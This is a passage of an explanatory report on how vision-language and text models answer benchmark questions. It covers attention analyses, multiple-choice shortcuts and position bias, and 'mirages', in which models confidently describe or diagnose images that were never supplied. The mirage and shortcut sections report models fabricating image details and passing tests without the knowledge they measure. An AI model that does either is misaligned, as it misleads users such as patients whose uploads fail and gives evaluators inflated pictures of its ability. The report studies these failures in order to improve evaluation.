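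Researchers also disagree about how far attention explains what a model does. An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another, but it doesn't show what information passes between them or whether later layers use it. Rollout also assumes that every layer's output is half attention and half unchanged input. The 19% and 12% are therefore useful for comparing formats, but they aren't the shares of an answer that came from the object.

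### Attending to the right place and still getting it wrong

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Liu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers on a dataset in which people had marked the evidence for each question. In the deeper layers, models attended much more to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, a model attended to the right text but gave an answer that linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training data.

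This is compatible with the results on question format, because a model can attend more to a chair than to the wall behind it in both formats and still attend less to the chair when the question is closed. But it means that attending to the right place isn't enough.

Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of the picture that had received little attention from the selected deeper layers and asked the question again. Across eight models and four tests, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one rose by an average of 5.7 points. Simply telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed the share by less than one point in either direction.

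They take this as evidence that the models had perceived the relevant details but not used them. But for four of the models, the edits relied on the attention of another model, Qwen2.5-VL. One of those four, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, had the largest gain (11.1 points), so that gain doesn't show that LLaVA had found the evidence itself. The other four models used attention from their own model family and gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Darkening the background may also have made the picture easier to process, so even those gains could come partly from better perception.

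The tests asked for short answers from documents, signs and receipts, without offering options. Models can therefore fail to use visual evidence on open questions too, although a closed question could make this worse.

### Visual information that the language model doesn't use

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) looked for unused information without relying on attention. They compared complete multimodal models with their image encoders. In one test, a reference image has a dot on it and a second image has four labelled dots, one of which marks the matching point. To test the encoder alone, they took its vector at the reference dot and chose the labelled dot with the most similar vector. They gave the complete model the same pictures with a multiple-choice question.

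These are the results, in per cent, for models built on DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points between views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching corresponding parts of objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Judging which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Finding the picture of a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

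On the two matching tasks, the complete model did no better than guessing (25%), although its image encoder contained enough information to do much better. The models also chose each option about as often with the real image as with a blank one, so their answers largely reflected the language model's bias toward certain options.

Fu and colleagues found that their readout still worked in most layers of the language model, apart from sharp drops in the final layer on some tasks, so the information had not disappeared along the way. They then tried to improve the prompt by training up to ten extra vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, but this helped only slightly. They also trained the encoder, the language model and the component that connects them separately, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

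The encoder had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers knew which vectors mattered and how to compare them, while the complete model had to work that out from the question. To judge distance, they also trained a separate readout on top of the encoder. A model may therefore be unable to report a detail that researchers can recover from its vectors.

That makes these failures different from a wrong answer about a cap that the same model can describe. All the questions here were closed, so there is no sign that the models would have done better in another format. If they couldn't have described the information either, the cause was an inability in the language model rather than the encoder.

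### Getting the facts right but failing to combine them

Some closed questions require a step that the corresponding description tasks don't. In Wu and Latecki's study, for example, the model had to compare two objects to answer the yes/no question. When the model described each object separately, the researchers made the comparison themselves.

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) studied a much harder version of this step. They showed models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour and other properties. The models had to choose a set of items that stayed within the budgets, met other requirements and could be used together.

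Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 cards correctly when it saw them one at a time. But when it had to choose three items from a grid of eight, it found the valid set 5.75% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 1.8% of the time, since only one of the 56 possible sets is valid.

In 362 of the 400 eight-card grids, the model correctly answered every question about the individual cards while looking at the whole grid, but it chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those grids, so the crowded grid was not the main problem. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finding the items wasn't the main difficulty either. It picked out the right items 97.5% of the time when the request described them, but found a valid combination only 12.25% of the time.

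Much of the difficulty was not visual. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly but succeeded on 19.75% of the eight-card grids. When the researchers gave it the same facts as text, its success rate rose only to 33.5%.

This experiment shows that a model can report every relevant fact correctly and still fail to use them together. Some of the wrong answers about matching colours may have had the same cause, although the experiment doesn't compare question formats, and choosing items under several constraints is far harder than comparing two colours. This explanation is less convincing for the beige cap, where the model only had to compare one colour in the picture with one word in the question.

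### When text outweighs the image

A misleading suggestion in a question, such as the racer's long sleeves, may also affect the answer more than the image does. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger form of this in *Words or Vision* by giving ten models an image, a question and a short text that contradicted the image, along with a warning that the text might be wrong.

Adding a false description of the image lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQA-v2 questions from 79% to 29%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 71%, while Claude Sonnet's stayed at about 67%. A question makes no claim about the image, so it should influence a model less than a false description does. But models that follow text as readily as LLaVA-NeXT-7B are likely to be more vulnerable to a misleading question.

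Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six models conflicting cues from text and images. The models made some use of the images. They gave more weight to whichever source was more reliable, but adjusted less than an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

Deng and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from training, because models learn from far more text alone than text paired with images. The order of training may matter too. Developers often teach a finished language model to process images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, examined the effects of introducing images late in training.

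In one experiment, researchers trained models on a total of 1 trillion tokens and introduced images either at the start or after 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text. The later the images arrived, the worse the models did on most visual tests. But starting later also cut the training on mixed text and images from 1 trillion tokens to as few as 200 billion, which could explain much of the decline.

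A second experiment removed that problem by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after a text-only phase of varying length. Each model processed image tokens with a separate set of parameters, and these parameters always started with random values. After a longer text-only phase, they produced weaker signals, both during training and when the model processed images. The vectors for the tokens that mark the start and end of an image also shrank, and less attention went to the image.

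The researchers call this "vision laziness". The term refers to visual parameters that training leaves underused, and does not involve comparing two answers. The evidence for it is indirect, because a weaker signal can still carry the necessary information. In a larger comparison, using models with 13.5 billion parameters, introducing images early raised the average visual understanding score from 40.7 to 43.1 and the language score from 51.8 to 54.3, so the benefit was not specific to vision.

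None of these training experiments compared open and closed questions. A model with underdeveloped visual parameters would presumably rely more on a question's wording, and this reliance would do the most harm when the wording suggests a wrong answer.

### Training on one-word answers

The answers that models learn from might also contribute. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training models to explain before they answer could reduce laziness, but they did not test the idea.

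One plausible reason is training, which adjusts a model according to how well it predicts each token of the right answer. A one-word answer gives the model only one word to learn from, and it may be able to guess that word from the question alone. A description contains dozens of words, including details that nobody could predict without the image. A model trained mostly on yes/no answers could therefore reach a low error without learning to check the image.

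Xie and Alanwar report a similar effect in a model that controls a robot. During training, they added a visual tag to every frame to identify the task. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction already provided the same information. Controlling a robot is very different from answering questions, but the result fits the idea that training won't teach a model to use visual information it doesn't need.

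A direct test would be to train three copies of one model on the same images and facts: one with yes/no answers, one with one-word open answers such as "leather", and one with full descriptions. No such experiment seems to have been published. The copy trained on one-word answers would be needed because Fan and colleagues found that models paid more attention to the relevant object when the question was open, even if the answer was a single word. If only the copy trained on yes/no answers did badly on closed questions, the likely cause would be how easy those answers are to guess, not how short they are.

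## How do models pass multiple-choice tests without knowing the answer?

A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so a model only has to tell it apart from a few wrong ones. On text-only tests, models often score much higher this way than when they answer in their own words. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models, all but one released in 2025 or 2026, on 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. The models averaged 82% accuracy with the options and 51% without.

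Lucky guesses account for only about six of those 31 points. The rest comes from some mixture of knowledge that the options help bring out, shortcuts, and questions that make little sense without their options.

### Ways to find the right option

A model can eliminate options it knows are false. It can also pick up cues from how the wrong options (distractors) are written. The right answer may be the longest, for example, or the only one of its kind. If the options are distinctive enough, a model can infer the question from them. It may also tend to pick a certain letter or position, which is correct whenever the right answer is there. In a calculation, it can work backwards by trying each option in the problem.

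*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an item that a model can solve in two of these ways without seeing the question. The options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, which is the correct answer. A model looking for the odd one out would pick the can because it is the only drink. A model trying to infer the question might notice that the other three don't break down naturally, guess that the topic is recycling, and pick the can. Finding the odd one out requires no knowledge of waste, but inferring the question requires much of what it was presumably meant to test.

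Changing the options can reveal how a model chose its answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) used a question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer. The model switched to the glass bottle, which was now the odd one out.

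### Hiding the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) was the first systematic test of how well language models choose answers when they see only the options, without the question. It tested four open models on three benchmarks, ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped the models pick the right ones.

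To check whether the models had memorised the answer key, the researchers showed them the question with four blank options, or with the right answer repeated four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and accuracy stayed close to the baseline. The researchers also asked LLaMA to write the missing question and then answer it. In a sample of 50 items where LLaMA chose the right option this way, 43 of the invented questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those matched the meaning of the original.

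Newer models are better at choosing answers without seeing the questions. Balepur and colleagues tested twelve models in the 2025 study, and GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC this way. When a model's written reasoning included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original for 83% of correct ARC answers and 9% of wrong ones. This reasoning passed the researchers' consistency checks, but it may still not reflect how the models chose their answers.

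Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out how many cues the options contain. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options alone | Corrected for guessing |
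|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. The extra options made guessing less useful but introduced more cues to the right answer. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, yet the trained model scored even higher on it than on the original (87%).

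These scores show that the cues exist, but a model that is given the question may not need them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues flagged an item as having a shortcut only if models solved it without the question and failed to infer what the question was. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the second condition reduced the share of flagged items from 83% to 6%. Removing the flagged items from all twelve benchmarks they audited did not change the ranking of ten models.

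The stricter count may be too high, because a model could recall a question instead of inferring it. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the medical questions from their options. Models were 7 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and the gap was 15 points when they had to answer without options. But for every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, so recognising questions doesn't explain most of the score.

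### Preferring a letter or position

A model that answers "A" whenever it is unsure will do well on a test where "A" is often right. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, traced this bias mainly to the letters. A model gives some letters a higher probability regardless of the options' content. The position of an option had a smaller and less regular effect. The paper's correction, PriDe, estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the model's answer probabilities.

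*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on MMLU by putting every right answer at A, then every right answer at B, and so on. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions.

| Model | Answering directly | After a prompt to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
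| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning before answering reduced the bias in most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less of it in its extended reasoning mode. The bias was often worse in other languages. GPT-5.2's difference rose to 20.8 points in Chinese, even with the prompt to think step by step.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) separates position bias from cues in the content of the options on a Ukrainian exam for judges. Suppose a model chooses A 92% of the time, whatever the options say. It scores 92% when every right answer is at A. Its scores with the right answers at B, C and D add up to 8%, because it chooses those three letters only 8% of the time in total. The average over the four positions is 25%, the chance level, so any average above that must come from the content of the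 options.

Llama 3.1 8B behaved almost exactly like this, and its 29% score without the questions came largely from a preference for A. By contrast, GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above what its preference for certain answer positions would give, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24 points above. For most of the eighteen models in this comparison, the difference was three points or less.

Ovcharov got these results after trying to remove questions whose options gave away the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of the 11,990 questions eight times, seeing only the options, in random order, and Ovcharov dropped the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 52%, so filtering with one model may leave clues that a stronger model can use.

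### Reasoning with the options in view

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can use the options for more than recognising a likely answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They asked questions without options, with options from the start, and with options shown only after the model had worked out an answer.

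Their measure of exploitation is the accuracy that a model gains from the options beyond lucky guesses. If M is its multiple-choice accuracy, F its accuracy in its own words and k the number of options, then

E = (M − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

This equals M − [F + (1 − F)/k], where the part in square brackets is the score expected from knowledge plus guessing. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly in its own words should get 70% with four options. If it gets 90%, its exploitation is 20 points.

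Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Reasoning models generally exploited the options most. OpenAI's o3 had less room to gain because it already scored 77% without options. A program marked the free-form answers by comparing them with the expected number, expression or phrase, so it may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently, which would have widened the gap.

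Multiple choice remained a good guide to how well a model could answer in its own words if the model did all its reasoning before it saw the options. This was easiest to test with ordinary models, which can pick a letter as soon as they see the options, because most reasoning models start reasoning again at that point.

Models get some multiple-choice questions right by calculating a wrong answer and choosing the option closest to it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes frontier models doing this, sometimes after noting that their own result wasn't listed. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, so it isn't the main explanation.

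They also replaced the right answer with a version of "none of the above" in a quarter of the four-option questions. DeepSeek-R1-70B selected it on 58% of those questions and mostly chose a wrong option on the rest. Some of the questions it missed were probably too hard for it in any format, but it may have been able to answer others only when the right answer was among the options.

Options can also make reasoning worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did substantially better on HiToM, a test of tracking what characters believe about each other's beliefs, when researchers removed the options. With options, the models often stopped following the story and tried to justify one choice or another. But Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 56% to 51% when the options were removed.

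### Grading answers in the model's own words

Free-form answers need a grader that can recognise different wordings of the same answer. Chandak and colleagues propose "answer matching", in which the model under test receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing, without having to solve the problem itself.

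They first tried this on MATH, a set of competition problems where a program can check answers reliably. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with a reference answer but only 0.72 without one. Multiple-choice results reached 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't answer in their own words.

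On two benchmarks with answers in ordinary language, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without the options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested got about 60%. Several of OpenAI's smaller models moved up in the rankings, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro.

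Rankings don't always change with the format. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the day's news in both formats. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, but the order of the models was the same with each of three graders. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models, which gave closely matched ones more chances to swap places.

The medical results fall in between. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10 points when questions came with answer options and by 13 when they didn't, so multiple choice made the small models look closer to the large ones. Google's two MedGemma models, which specialise in medicine, lost the most when the options were removed (40 and 38 points).

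The 31-point average drop probably overstates how much the models relied on the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all of their questions, whereas Chandak and colleagues had discarded more than half of theirs for having several possible answers or being too vague without options. A question such as "Which of these is a risk factor?" has many correct answers if the options are removed, and a grader with a single reference answer may reject most of them.

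At least one model may also have reasoned less on the open questions, which could partly explain its lower score on them. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and 530 without, counting the prompt. Other small models used under 2,000 with the options, so most of Qwen's 5,700 must have been reasoning.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer the same way every time, with no dispute about whether the answer was close enough. The grading costs almost nothing, but Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses when given options, so answer matching cost no more overall in their tests.

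Mistakes in grading free answers can look like a format gap. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, people accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers but a model grader accepted only 62%, mostly because it rejected correct answers for not being specific enough.

A faulty reference answer does more damage. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when model graders received deliberately wrong reference solutions, their average error rose from 4–12% of the available marks to 29–60%, and they gave some correct answers almost no marks. Leaving out the reference doesn't solve the problem, since *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that graders without one tend to accept wrong answers. Multiple-choice answer keys can be wrong too, but scoring against them doesn't add a grader's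 mistakes.

Multiple-choice results also reflect general ability. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the ability of 189 models from their answers to 31,554 multiple-choice items. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the models' standing on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two responses. The method also used which wrong options each model favoured, so accuracy alone may not predict the votes as well. A high correlation across so many models can also hide large errors for individual ones.

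Better answer options might preserve the advantages of the multiple-choice format, but attempts to improve them have had side effects. *BenchMarker* found that 22% of MMLU-Pro items had more than one correct option, compared with 10% in MMLU. In one item about how much an atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but the model-written distractor "does not change" is also correct.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) gives each question 100 options, which reduces the chance of guessing correctly to 1% and reveals differences between models that score almost perfectly on ordinary tests. However, some models resorted to choosing one of the first few options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) has models match many questions to one shared pool of answers. Testers can remove some of the right answers and count how often a model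 answers those questions anyway, without needing another model to grade the responses.

### When is it lazy to use the options?

Eliminating wrong options can take knowledge of the subject. A model that rejects a drug because it would harm the patient is using partial medical knowledge rather than a shortcut, even if it couldn't have named the right drug unaided. Picking the car engine because it doesn't belong in a kitchen is lazy, because that reasoning has nothing to do with heat or chemistry and fails when the distractors change. Choosing A out of habit is a bias, which is weak evidence of how much effort the model made.

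In other cases, whether a right answer shows the relevant knowledge depends on what the test is meant to measure. Putting each option into an equation is sound mathematics, but it shows that a model can check a solution, which is easier than finding one. One item in the Ukrainian exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "various everyday transactions". Ovcharov points out that telling them apart requires knowing the civil code. A model that recognises the legal wording has therefore learned some law, but if it can do so without reading the question, its answer doesn't show that it can apply that law to a case.

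Some real tasks come with options, such as choosing among the treatments a hospital offers, but they are a small part of what people ask chatbots to do. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. They suggest having models justify their choices, so that a marker can give partial credit for good reasoning and spot right answers with poor explanations. The marker would still have to judge whether an explanation describes how the model chose or only defends the choice afterwards.

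## How can models answer questions about images they were never shown?

The wording of a question about a picture often reveals part of the answer, so a model can score above chance without seeing the picture. Many models also describe the missing picture in detail without mentioning that it is missing.

The first problem is as old as visual question answering. The instructions for the original VQA dataset were meant to prevent this problem, but later studies found that models often relied on language priors, as Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) note in *Detect Before You Leap*. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues tried to fix this with VQA-v2, which pairs a question with two similar pictures for which the correct answers differ. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times and gets at most one right.

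### Describing a picture that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. They distinguish this from hallucination, which they define as inventing details within a genuine task, such as adding an object to a picture the model received. Under Bengio and colleagues' broader definition of hallucination, most mirages would be hallucinations too.

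To measure how often mirages occur, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions about pictures in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds and floor plans. They sent the models the questions without images or further instructions. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%.

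The replies could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave BYR 3342 as the number on a Texas licence plate and 98 as the exact number of people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

This method counts every confident reply, even one that describes no picture. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, had people check 420 replies and found that only about half of the ones a similar judge flagged were real mirages. But their test included mismatched images, and the judge also flagged fair descriptions of those. Phantom-0 sent no images, so it can't have had that problem.

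Mirage rates depend heavily on the instructions around a question. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models detected the missing image more often in their public chat interfaces, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

Strict answer formats can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to answer 89% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and 54% of the time when the prompt was less strict. OpenAI says the difference arose because the model prioritized following the format over declining to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 Thinking tried to answer only 34% of the time with either prompt.

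Ahmed and colleagues found the same tendency in a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images from 45% to 90%. Some mirages are therefore lazy answers, since these models can detect that something is wrong with the image but do so less often when asked for a short reply.

In medical mirages, models tend to report disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, such as a chest X-ray or a photo of a mole, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal", but in total it diagnosed diseases more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt said that there was an attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have encouraged the model to find something wrong. Still, a patient whose upload fails could send a similar request.

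More recent models also answer when they haven't been given the right image. Miah and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. They asked each question separately with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, one from another field, and a black image. The reported mirage rates ran from 57% to 75%, but these are shares of all cases, including the quarter that had the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Among only the cases with a wrong or black image, the rates ran from 76% to 100%.

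### What the mirage score measures

A model's blind accuracy is its accuracy on questions about images when it answers without the images. Asadi and colleagues divide blind accuracy by the model's accuracy with the images to get what they call the mirage score. Four leading models had average mirage scores of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

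The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required models to select exactly one answer, so a model could decline only by disobeying. The mirage score therefore reflects how much a model can get from the text, and the mirage rate on Phantom-0 better measures how readily it reports that an image is missing.

The score also makes no allowance for luck. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes/no questions right with images and flips a coin without them. Its mirage score is 50/80, or 62.5%, even though it has learned nothing from the wording. Applying the standard correction for guessing to both accuracies gives, with c as the chance level:

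corrected score = (blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

The coin-flipping model then scores zero. Asadi and colleagues published the number of correct blind answers for three models on three benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). These counts are enough to calculate both versions of the score. All figures are in per cent.

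| Benchmark and chance level | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
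| MicroVQA (20) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, so these models still achieved nearly half of their above-chance performance without the images. The MMMU-Pro result is striking because its creators had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

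In the table, Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA was not higher than the accuracy it gained from images, although Asadi and colleagues report that blind accuracy was higher for every model and benchmark. The counts may come from a different run. On every benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the three models with images and the worst without them. It may have made more use of the images, or it may simply have failed more often to pick an answer as instructed when the image was missing.

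### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 categories and higher in five.

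They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the text when it knows that the image is missing, but also picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image. That is possible, but they compared the two prompts on only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked it to explain its choice, which could have changed how it answered. Whatever the cause, developers who test only with a guessing prompt may miss some of the questions that models can answer without the image.

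Familiarity with a benchmark also seems to help. Gemini 3 Pro answered more MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without the images when the prompt named the dataset. During training, the model may have learned the typical patterns of these benchmarks or seen some of the questions.

### Beating radiologists without seeing an X-ray

To find out how well a model can answer a benchmark's image questions from the text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. The model had been released about nine months before the benchmark. On held-out test questions, it did better than all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference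 ones.

The comparison was uneven because the model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, while the radiologists had presumably had no such practice and were reading the X-rays. The result shows that patterns in ReXVQA's questions and options are enough for a high score. Chandak and colleagues showed something similar for text benchmarks by training a model on the options alone. The ReXVQA result doesn't show that the leading models used those patterns when they were given the X-rays.

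### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method called B-Clean. Each model first answers the entire benchmark without images. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

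Much of this could be luck. If three models guess independently among five options, all three will be wrong on 0.8³, or 51%, of the questions, so B-Clean would remove the other 49%. It would remove 58% of questions with four options and 88% of yes/no questions. Every additional model raises these figures.

Ahmed and colleagues checked the rule against chance with five models and 4,751 questions. Without the image, at least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but at least one of five random guessers would have been right on 70%. For yes/no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. The models could score below chance because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. At least one model was right on 17.5% of the open questions, which is much better evidence that the text contained clues, because open questions are hard to get right by luck.

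The three models in the original test also tended to succeed on different questions. Given their blind accuracies on MicroVQA, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions if their successes were independent, and it actually removed 77%. If all three had relied on the same obvious cues, their successes would have overlapped more and B-Clean would have removed fewer questions. Luck would produce this pattern, but so would differences in the cues the models used or the material they had memorized.

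Accuracy with images was usually much lower on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA. Lucky guesses can't explain these falls, because removing questions at random doesn't lower the expected score. Most of the questions that models got right with images must have been ones that some model could also get right without images. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 with images was right on about 75% of the removed questions and 15% of the remaining ones.

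The 15.4% isn't GPT-5.1's true visual accuracy either, because B-Clean tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, along with very hard questions and ones with a faulty answer key. A doctor who combined a patient's history with a scan would probably also do worse on these questions than on the full test. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and use them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

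Even those comparisons are uncertain. Rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only second and third place swapped, and Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions out of 428.

It is simpler to keep all the questions and report accuracy with and without the images. Ahmed and colleagues did this with five models on ten datasets. The table shows the average results, in per cent, for six of the datasets.

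| Dataset | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 12 | 89 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9 | 84 |
| InfographicVQA | 34 | 88 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61 | 74 |
| MicroVQA | 57 | 60 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41 | 43 |

The models needed the image to read a document, but having the image made almost no difference on the expert medical and microscopy questions. These averages cover only questions that a model answered usably both with and without the image. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them, so its contribution to the averages comes from relatively few questions. A limit on reply length also cut off some answers. These problems are far too small to explain the contrast between documents and expert medicine, so a high mirage score may reflect the benchmark more than the model.

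### Medical questions that need the image

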